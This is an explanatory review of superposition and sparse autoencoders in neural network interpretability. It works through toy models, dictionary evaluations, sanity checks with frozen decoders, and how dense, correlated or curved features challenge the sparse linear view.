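# Superposition in neural networks when features are dense, composed or curved

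## Features, directions and what counts as dense

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output by examining the numbers inside it. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or part of a word). The length of this list is the layer's width, m. The individual numbers, or neurons, rarely correspond to anything we can name, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this image contains a dog". Its value is zero when the property is absent.

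In the most influential account of how activation vectors hold features, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and only a few features are active on any one input. If both are true, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The account works best for rare, unrelated, one-dimensional features. It is much less clear what happens when many features are active at once, when some are active nearly all the time, when concepts combine independent factors, or when a quantity such as the day of the week lies on a curve.

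### Directions in activation space

Researchers have not settled what a feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the account its current form, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seemed too broad because it admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand. This seemed too narrow, since a protein-folding model might represent a chemical structure nobody knows yet. They used the third, which is admittedly slightly circular. It defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

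The mathematics is simpler than the definition. Let d be the number of features, let f be the list of their values on one input, and let w₁, …, w_d be the feature directions, each a vector of length m. The activation vector is then

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where the matrix W has the feature directions as its columns. If a token is French with value 2 and part of a recipe with value 1, the activation vector is twice the French direction plus the recipe direction. Only this last step is linear. Deciding whether a text is in French may take many nonlinear layers.

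The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activation vectors approximately have this form. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it relative to a given list of properties: each property has a direction, and on typical inputs h is close to the sum of these directions, each scaled by its property's value. The choice of list matters. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment on a small model trained on games of Othello, in which linear probes (linear readouts fitted to labelled examples) could tell black stones from white only 62–75% of the time. When the experimenters relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%. The first result alone might have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear representation.

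Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses have linear directions, from a weak version, that some do. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, while the weak one is nearly impossible to refute. They propose testing one feature at a time, at a stated layer of a stated model on stated data, and checking separately whether a linear map can read the feature off the activations and whether the network uses it. A successful probe shows only that the feature can be read off. Testing whether the network uses it requires intervening, for example by removing the direction from the activations (ablation) or adding more of it (steering), and measuring how the output changes.

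Some recent papers make sparsity part of the hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires that at most a fixed number of features be nonzero on any input, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) likewise defines the hypothesis in terms of sparse combinations. It seems better to separate the claim that h = Wf from the claim that f is sparse. The equation can hold when every feature is active on every input, and sparsity matters only for recovering the values of f from h.

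### Superposition, and why polysemantic neurons do not prove it

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions. It has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal ones, however, so a layer can hold more than m features if it tolerates some overlap. The cost of overlap appears in the readout, the procedure that recovers feature values from the activation vector. A linear readout of feature i multiplies h by some vector vᵢ, which gives

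vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ.

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with vᵢ. If five other features are active with value 1 and each overlaps by 0.1, the readout of an absent feature is 0.5.

Overlapping feature directions do not always interfere, because vᵢ need not equal wᵢ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". Suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8). The readout vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 on the cat direction and 0 on the happy direction, so it recovers "cat" perfectly. When there are more features than the m dimensions, no set of linear readouts can cancel all the interference.

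Prieto and colleagues accordingly define superposition by two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

- every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with that of at least one other (interference), and
- a single readout recovers the value of each feature to within a chosen tolerance (recoverability).

They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the readout's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the feature's average. The readout may be nonlinear. They call superposition linear when a linear readout suffices and nonlinear when it does not. Strictly, the cat and happy directions satisfy both conditions with two features in two dimensions. But most authors use "superposition" to mean that there are more recoverable features than dimensions, which is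 also the case that matters most for interpretability.

Superposition became popular as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are very common. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the neurons of the older model GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45°, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), gives the first neuron the value 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so both respond to both features. The directions are still orthogonal, and rotating back restores the original values exactly.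 As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the mixing depends on the coordinate system, whereas the overlap between directions does not change under rotation. Chan adds that a layer 10,000 neurons wide might represent only ten features, each spread across the neurons. Recovering those ten would only require finding the right rotation, which is much easier than recovering features in superposition.

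### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition can be worked out by hand. Shi and colleagues store two independent features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number. Each feature is 1 (on) with probability p and 0 (off) otherwise. Their directions are +1 and −1, so the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂.

A simple nonlinear readout uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is on, h = 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0. If only the second is on, h = −1 and the estimates are 0 and 1. If neither is on, h = 0 and both estimates are 0. The estimates are correct in all three cases. If both features are on, their contributions cancel, so h is again 0 and both estimates are incorrectly 0.

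That last pattern has probability p², and it produces a squared error of 1 on each feature. The variance of an on/off feature is p(1 − p), so for each feature

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

Recovery is close to perfect for rare features and deteriorates quickly as features become more common. At p = 0.5, the readout does no better than guessing the average.

The best linear readout of f₁ from h explains exactly half the variance of f₁, whatever the value of p. Since f₂ is independent of f₁, the covariance of f₁ with h equals the variance of f₁, and the variance of h is twice the variance of f₁. A linear probe fitted to this layer would score R² = 0.5 on features that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly, so a mediocre probe score is weak evidence that a network lacks a feature.

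The alternative to sharing the dimension is to store the first feature alone and drop the second. If the readout always reports the dropped feature as 0, the total error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing has the lower error when p is below 0.5. Shi and colleagues note that guessing the dropped feature's average is better than guessing 0. This reduces the error of dropping to p(1 − p), so sharing with the ReLU readout has the lower error only when p is below 1/3.

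| p | R², ReLU readout | R², best linear readout | Total error, shared dimension with ReLU | Total error, second feature dropped (guess 0) | Total error, second feature dropped (guess average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The linear readout also becomes more accurate than the ReLU readout when p exceeds one third. Its total error on the shared dimension is p(1 − p), the same as that of dropping one feature and guessing its average, so sharing never reduces the error with a linear readout. The one-third threshold is specific to this ReLU readout. A more flexible readout could return an intermediate guess whenever h = 0, which at p = 0.4 would lower the total error to about 0.22, just below the 0.24 for dropping a feature. Whether features "fit" in a layer therefore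 depends on how often they are active, which readout is used and what the alternative to sharing is.

### Three meanings of "dense"

The word "dense" has three uses in this literature, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

"Sparse" and "dense" can describe how many neurons are nonzero. Older networks often used ReLU inside their layers, which sets many neurons to exactly zero. Most current language models use smoother functions, and Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, observe that many values in these models are close to zero but not exactly zero. This kind of sparsity matters for making models run faster, but it has little bearing on superposition. A feature direction usually has nonzero entries in most coordinates, so a single active feature is enough to make nearly every number in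 the activation vector nonzero.

"Dense" can describe a single feature that is active on a large share of inputs, so that its activation probability p is high. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 10% of tokens for the latents of sparse autoencoders. Researchers dispute whether these frequently active latents correspond to anything a model uses.

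"Dense" can also describe an input on which many features are active together. The number of features active on one input is k, and its average is the sum of each feature's probability of being active, p, or dp if all d features have the same p. A higher p therefore raises the average k, but either can be high without the other. With 10,000 features at p = 0.001, an input activates ten features on average. With a million features at the same p, it activates a thousand, even though each feature is just as rare. Conversely, a layer with five features that are always on and thousands that almost never are has a few very high values of p but a low k.

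Neuroscientists have long distinguished these two quantities. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* uses "lifetime sparseness" for a neuron that responds to few stimuli and "population sparseness" for a population in which few neurons are active at any moment. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* reports that the two are surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes. The distinction also matters for interference, because a thousand rare features add a different disturbance each time, while a feature that is always on adds the same kind of disturbance to every input. If that feature's value barely varies, a constant correction can remove most of the disturbance.

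### The tied ReLU autoencoder

Most of the theory of superposition comes from a small autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. Here the input is the list of feature values f, so the experimenters know the true features, which nobody does for a language model.

They generate the data as follows. Each of the d features is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the list to h = Wf, with m smaller than d, and reconstructs it as

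f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The autoencoder is "tied" because the same matrix W encodes and decodes the features, so each feature's readout vector is its own direction. The estimate of feature i is the ReLU of ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ, plus the interference from the other features, Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ, plus a constant bᵢ. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared reconstruction error, weighted by an importance that the experimenters assign to each feature. With directions +1 and −1 and b = 0, the estimate is the same as the readout in the two-feature example.

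The ReLU sets negative interference on an absent feature to zero, so it adds no error. A slightly negative bᵢ lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, but it also shrinks the true values a little. For a feature that the network does not store, a positive bᵢ supplies the average value as a guess. Without the ReLU, the network is linear and never gains by storing more than m features.

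After training, the length of wᵢ shows whether the network stores feature i (close to 1 if so, close to 0 if not), and the inner products between columns of W show which features have overlapping directions. Typical runs use 20 features in 5 dimensions, 80 in 20, or 400 in 30. When features are always active, the network keeps only the m most important ones. As p falls, it begins to store extra features along overlapping directions.

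It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. One reason for doubt is that the toy network's training goal penalizes all positive interference that gets past its ReLU, whereas a real network presumably learns to ignore interference too small to affect its output. Chan takes this difference as a sign that the toy model may be wrong in an important way.

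### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a trained language model researchers can record h, but they know neither f nor W. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that tries to estimate both. It takes an activation vector h from one place in the model and computes

z = σ(Uh + b), and then ĥ = Dz + c.

The first step turns the activation vector into a list z of values, most of them zero. The list is usually far longer than m, and the researcher sets its length in advance. The second step adds up the corresponding columns of D to rebuild the activation vector. The entries of z, called latents, are candidate feature values, and the columns of D are candidate feature directions. U, b and c are also learned, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

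Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. Shi and colleagues review several ways to enforce sparsity. The original method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values, which also pushes those values below what good reconstruction needs. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries on each input. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalise the number of latents that exceed their thresholds. The average number of active latents per token is called L0, and it is the closest researchers can get to measuring k in practice.

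The number of latents active on a token is not the same as k, because the training procedure sets it. A TopK autoencoder limited to 50 latents will describe every token with at most 50, whether the model was using ten features or five hundred. The total number of latents is an equally poor guide to d. One dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which about 12 million are ever active. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and its developers caution that training 30 million latents would not prove that 30 million features exist.

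An SAE never reconstructs the activation vector h perfectly. The difference between h and the reconstruction ĥ is the SAE residual, e = h − ĥ, which is the part of h that the latents fail to capture. Researchers who want to study latents without disturbing the model add the residual back. For instance, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts an SAE after each of a model's 26 layers, with 425,984 latents in all, and passes on ĥ + e, which equals h, at every layer. The model then runs exactly as before, but an explanation in terms of latents cannot account for anything in e.

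### The assumptions at stake

Both autoencoders assume a linear format, in which an activation vector is a sum of separate contributions. An SAE can rebuild h only by adding columns of D. If a network stores something in another format, the SAE will either approximate it with several latents or leave it in the residual.

They also assume that each feature needs only one dimension, so that a single number along a fixed direction can represent it. This is plausible for "is in French", but it may not hold for the day of the week if Sunday has to lie next to both Saturday and Monday, which is possible on a circle but not on a line. The linear format can be kept without this assumption if a feature may occupy a plane or a larger subspace and its contribution is still added to the others.

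Sparse activity involves two assumptions, low p and low k, and whether they hold depends partly on how one divides the world into features. Chan gives the example of a library whose books vary in genre and language. The feature "Is this book in English?" can be off for most books, but a network that stored "language" as a single feature would have it active all the time, because every book has a language.

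Independence is the easiest of the assumptions to overlook. In the toy data, each feature is drawn separately, and the usual SAE penalty applies to each latent regardless of which others are active. Real features are not independent. In text, for example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together. In the two-feature example, the ReLU readout fails only when both features are active. If the features exclude each other, as "entirely in French" and "entirely in German" do, this never happens, and a single dimension stores both without error however common they are. If they always occur together, h is zero on every input and the same two directions store nothing.

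## The case for sparse linear features

Almost every concept is absent from almost all text, so most of the properties a language model might track are zero on any given token. Most sentences, for example, do not mention the Eiffel Tower, contain Python code or use Finnish. The case for the sparse linear view combines this sparsity with an argument about how networks compute.

### Why networks might store features this way

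The argument for representing features as directions comes from how networks are built. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues point out that the matrix multiplication accounts for the vast majority of the arithmetic operations. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step, using weights aligned with that direction. Networks can also represent features in more complicated formats, but extracting them might take several layers, so Elhage and colleagues expect these formats to be inefficient. They also cite an older finding about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender were a direction one could add or subtract.

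The argument that features can share dimensions comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing signals from few measurements. If at most k of d values are nonzero, a constant multiple of k log(d/k) suitable linear measurements is enough to recover all d values. For a million features with a hundred active, k log(d/k) is roughly 900. Sparse vectors can therefore be recovered after a compression that would lose information from dense ones. However, the theorem allows the recovery algorithm to be far more elaborate than one network layer, so it doesn't guarantee that the next layer can use the information that is present.

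Elhage and colleagues combine the two arguments to conjecture that the networks we observe noisily simulate much larger, sparser networks in which each neuron represents one feature. If so, interpretability has a well-defined goal, which is to recover the larger network.

### Weak and strong claims

The people who build SAEs mostly don't make the strong claim that all features have linear directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) make the weak claim that many do. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, they write that "many" activations are close to sparse linear combinations of learned directions, and they list the search for truly nonlinear features among their open problems.

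A dictionary (the list of directions an SAE learns) with a million useful latents supports the weak claim. The strong claim also requires explaining what is left in the SAE residual. If an auditor searches a dictionary for a latent that tracks deception and finds none, that would be reassuring if the strong claim holds and the dictionary is good enough. If only the weak claim holds, the model might still represent deception in some other way.

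### Dictionaries for large models

The first interpretable dictionaries came from small models, and it was unclear whether the method would scale. The best-known evidence that it does is Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. Anthropic trained SAEs of three sizes on activations from the middle of the model, and Shi and colleagues report that each explained at least 65% of the variance, measured as R² over whole activation vectors rather than single features. A sum of a few learned directions therefore accounts for most of the variation in the activations, though up to 35% remains unexplained.

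Open dictionaries now cover every layer of several model families. Gemma Scope 2 spans models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million latents per SAE. Google DeepMind (2025) described it as the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab that it knew of. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of 544 SAEs covering all layers of seven Qwen models, with up to 128,000 latents per SAE and either 50 or 100 active per token. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described another set for three Qwen models trained to follow instructions. These releases are some evidence that the same method works across models. But McDougall and colleagues caution that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.

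Variance explained is a particularly misleading measure. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, and these "massive activations" put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well will score well even if it reconstructs little else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The effect is milder in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share roughly doubles once the direction is excluded. How much the effect inflates the 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet depends on how that model's variance is distributed, which can't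 be inferred from the figure alone.

The corrected figures still give the view some support. With 64 active latents, Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 12–33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Using 64 principal components left more unexplained, even when Delisle and Tan chose the best 64 for each token. Activations seem to have sparse structure that a small set of fixed directions cannot capture.

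### Testing features against known facts and behaviour

Board games offer a cleaner test because we know what the model should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. They tried to reconstruct the board from latents that reliably indicated properties of the position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best dictionaries scored 0.85. Dictionaries for an untrained copy of the model scored 0.01, so the result reflects something the model learned. Linear probes, which were trained with labels, scored 0.98. It appears that the board is stored along linear directions and that SAEs recover much of it, but not all, without labels.

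Intervention can test whether a model uses the features an SAE finds. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model began answering an English prompt in English but switched to Chinese partway through. The Qwen Team ranked the latents by how strongly they activated on the faulty response and found one that tracked Chinese text. When they subtracted its direction during generation, the model answered entirely in English. In a second example, adding the direction of a classical-Chinese latent shifted a story from modern prose to a literary style. Both are single examples reported without success rates, so they show that such control is possible but give little evidence of how often it works.

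He and colleagues ran a similar test on refusals. They took one harmful request paired with a refusal, looked for latents that were often and strongly active on the refusal's words, and added those latents' directions while the model answered other prompts. This steered the models towards refusing both harmful and harmless requests. The scoring was crude because it counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. Adding a direction also shows only that the model responds to it, so removing one, as in the language-mixing case, is better evidence that the model was relying on it.

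Sparse latents can also make explanations shorter. In another study that Shi and colleagues review, Marks and colleagues looked for the parts of a small model that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But the explanation still depended on the SAE residual, since removing it at the main sites severely disrupted the model.

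### Superposition and scaling

If features share a layer's dimensions, the layer's width should limit how accurately a model can represent them. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) worked out how this limit affects the way models improve with size. They trained a version of the tied ReLU autoencoder on up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, with an average of one active per input. By varying the weight decay, they made the network store either a few features without overlap or all of them with overlap.

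A network that stores only the most frequent features makes errors on the ones it drops, so its loss is proportional to their total frequency. How quickly the loss falls as the network's width m grows depends on the data. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). If frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss may not follow a power law.

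When the network stores every feature, the loss comes from interference instead. If only feature j is active, the readout of feature i is off by about wᵢ·wⱼ, which adds a squared error of (wᵢ·wⱼ)². When there are many more unit vectors than the m dimensions that hold them, their average squared overlap cannot be much below 1/m, and the trained networks came close to that limit for their most frequent features. The loss falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. This scaling held for very different frequency patterns, as long as they were not too skewed (α below about 1.5).

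Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the models' losses to

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that greater width cannot remove, such as the inherent unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to the predicted 1. It means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss, compared with the predicted 50%.

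This agreement is only limited evidence about features. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured overlap in the output head, the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for each possible next token. The squared overlaps between its rows fell roughly as 1/m, but random vectors would follow the same trend, so this does not show that the models learned a careful arrangement. The output head is also an unusually easy case for superposition, since only one token comes next. The measurement does not cover more abstract features in the middle layers, where many may be active at once.

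The loss fit covers whole models, but the theory leaves out the transformer layers that do most of the processing. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss. They suggest that depth's contribution may shrink at a similar rate. If so, the exponent would be near 1 even though superposition accounts for only part of the improvement.

The result most relevant to dense features is that the toy network's loss rose roughly in proportion to the number of active features, while the exponent stayed the same. But the test covered only a narrow range, with an average of at most 1% of features active at once. With 1,000 features and frequencies proportional to 1/i, that average cannot exceed about 7.5 features, because at that point the most common feature is always on.

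### Dictionaries with frozen directions

The evidence from dictionaries faces a more basic doubt. SAEs might score well on the usual tests without finding the model's features at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by crippling the SAEs on purpose. They trained SAEs with tens of thousands of latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, alongside three kinds of control:

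- a frozen decoder, whose feature directions stay at their random starting values,
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, and
- a frozen encoder, in which the weights that determine when each latent is active stay random.

Everything else in the controls was trained as usual. If the standard evaluations measure whether an SAE has learned the right features, the controls should do much worse.

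On several evaluations they did not. One was automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict which other passages activate it. On this test, soft-frozen dictionaries scored 0.88 and fully trained ones 0.90. The table gives other results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well one latent or five together detect a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

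| Evaluation | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard evaluations cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right for automated interpretability and single-latent probing, because with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

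The causal editing result is less damaging than it first appears, because the control that matches the trained SAE's score is the soft-frozen one, whose directions can still move. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough for a latent to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to its starting direction, so soft-frozen dictionaries can still learn quite a lot about the model's features. When the directions cannot move at all, the editing score drops to 0.55.

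Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs, across both models, two SAE designs and all the frozen variants. Trained SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Shi and colleagues report that trained SAEs also do markedly better than dictionaries with frozen random directions on a stricter test of control, from Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). This test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". The experimenter may edit only a few latents and must change the answer to what it would be if the prompt had different names. Trained SAEs are still far from ideal on this task. In *SAGE* (2024), a dictionary built with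 labels for the relevant features succeeded in over 90% of edits, while SAEs often failed to change the answer even with 16 edits.

Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues bears directly on the 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average and some features much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all belonging to the most frequent features, and the fourth recovered 43%. This setting is demanding because the number of active features is 20% of the number of dimensions, whereas the number of active latents in the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B is 3–14% of the model's dimensions. Even so, the experiment shows that an SAE can explain two thirds of the variance while missing most of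 the features.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. The results do little to undermine the claim that features are linear, which rests partly on probes and interventions that need no SAE. But they do undermine the inference from "this latent has a sensible description" to "the model has this feature". The chess result and the name-editing task withstand this critique better because a random control clearly fails on both.

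### Replies on dense and curved features

Defenders of the view argue that features that are active most of the time can have their own dimensions. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that are always active receive orthogonal directions and do not interfere with one another. Fifty such features in a layer with 4,096 dimensions would take up about 1.2% of the space, leaving the rest for sparse features in superposition.

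Delisle and Tan's work gives this reply some support, because handling the dominant direction separately improved the rest of the dictionary. An ordinary SAE tends to rebuild that direction from dozens of latents, with a different set in each training run. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second run. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the SAEs disrupted the model by up to 44% less. However, the direction is not always a dense feature in the usual sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is dominant almost entirely because of the first token.

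The reply is harder to defend if there are many dense features, because each one uses up a whole dimension. We also can't count them just by looking at a dictionary. McDougall and colleagues found that a strong enough training penalty removes every latent that is active on more than 10% of tokens, whatever the model contains.

A sparse dictionary can approximate a quantity that lies on a curve by covering the curve with many short pieces, each with its own latent. For example, if the time of day is laid out on a circle, with 12 evenly spaced directions and only the nearest one active, the worst squared error is about 7% of the squared radius. With 120 directions it is about 0.07%. Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone does not prove that SAEs must leave something unexplained, because a larger dictionary can always approximate the curve more closely. However, the number of latents then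 depends on how finely the SAE divides the circle, and the dictionary contains no information about whether the 120 latents belong to one quantity or which of them are neighbours.

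## How stored features are lost as more are active at once

If sparsity is what lets features share dimensions, a network should be able to store fewer of them as sparsity falls. The toy models and theorems behind the sparse view predict that a network may drop a feature entirely, because storing it badly would produce a larger average error, or may store it in a way that works on most inputs but fails when certain other features are active. In the second case, the average error can stay low even though some inputs can no longer be read, so it matters whether a result is about average or worst-case error.

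### Five features in two dimensions

In the simplest experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the tied ReLU autoencoder has two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When every feature is active on every input, the network stores the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and drops the other three. When features are rarer, it fits in more by placing pairs in opposite directions along the same axis. When they are rarer still, it stores all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

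This follows from the loss, which is an average of the errors on inputs with no active features, one active feature, two, and so on, weighted by how often each group occurs. At p = 0.05, about 98% of inputs to this network have at most one active feature. A pentagon gives low error on these because the ReLU and a slightly negative bias remove the interference on absent features. At p = 0.5, only 19% of inputs have at most one active feature, so errors on the other 81% largely determine the best arrangement.

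Elhage and colleagues mapped the switch between strategies using two features and a single dimension. They varied p, and they varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The phase diagram has three regions. In one, the network drops the second feature. In another, it uses the dimension for the second feature alone, and in the third, it stores both features in opposite directions along the dimension.

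The boundaries are easy to work out for the on/off features of the earlier two-feature example. Let I be the importance of the second feature relative to the first. Sharing a dimension fails only when both features are on, so its expected loss is (1 + I)p². Dropping the second feature and guessing its average gives an expected loss of I·p(1 − p), and dropping the first gives p(1 − p). Sharing has the lowest loss when p is below both I/(1 + 2I) and 1/(2 + I). With equal importance, both limits are 1/3. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the lower limit is 1/12, so very unequal features share a dimension only if they are rare.

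The features in the original experiment take values between 0 and 1 rather than just 0 or 1. This moves the boundaries, but in both cases the best arrangement changes abruptly at a boundary. A tiny change in p can take a feature from half a dimension to none. The lowest achievable loss doesn't jump there, because the two strategies are equally good at the boundary.

At the dense end of the diagram, a network can also store a mixture of features instead of keeping only the most important ones. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the 2022 paper, that identifies this strategy in a version of the network without biases. When both features are important and often active, their directions can line up, so that the network stores roughly their average. For two always-active features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, storing the average gives a total error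 of 1/12, whereas storing one feature and reporting the other as 0 gives 1/3. If a bias lets the network report the dropped feature's mean instead of 0, dropping it also gives an error of 1/12. So when features are always active and equally important, the loss does not favor storing individual features over mixtures of them.

### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of the space each feature gets with a quantity they call dimensionality:

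Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The sum includes feature i itself, so if wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, only that term remains and Dᵢ is 1. Overlap with other features enlarges the denominator and lowers Dᵢ. For instance, when three features form a triangle, each direction has a squared overlap of 1/4 with each of the other two, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
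|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

These fractions appeared in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As features became sparser, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of p instead of falling steadily, because the networks kept using opposite pairs. The values for individual features clustered at the fractions in the table. The groups lay in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered only with the few others in its own group. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this pattern was "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

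The dimensionalities can't add up to more than m, so one feature gains room only if others lose it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a pentagon of equally important features at p = 0.05. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer to it. At some point the network abruptly dropped the rare feature and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. This supports the reply that very frequent features can get dimensions of their own, at least if there are only a few of them.

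Dimensionality describes the directions but doesn't measure how well a readout works. An opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/2 for every p, even though its ReLU readout gets worse as p rises.

### The kurtosis threshold

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity and treats it as a limited total to divide among features. If each increase in capacity reduces a feature's error by less than the previous one did, it can be better to spread capacity over many features. If each increase reduces the error by more, the best allocation gives every feature either a whole dimension or nothing.

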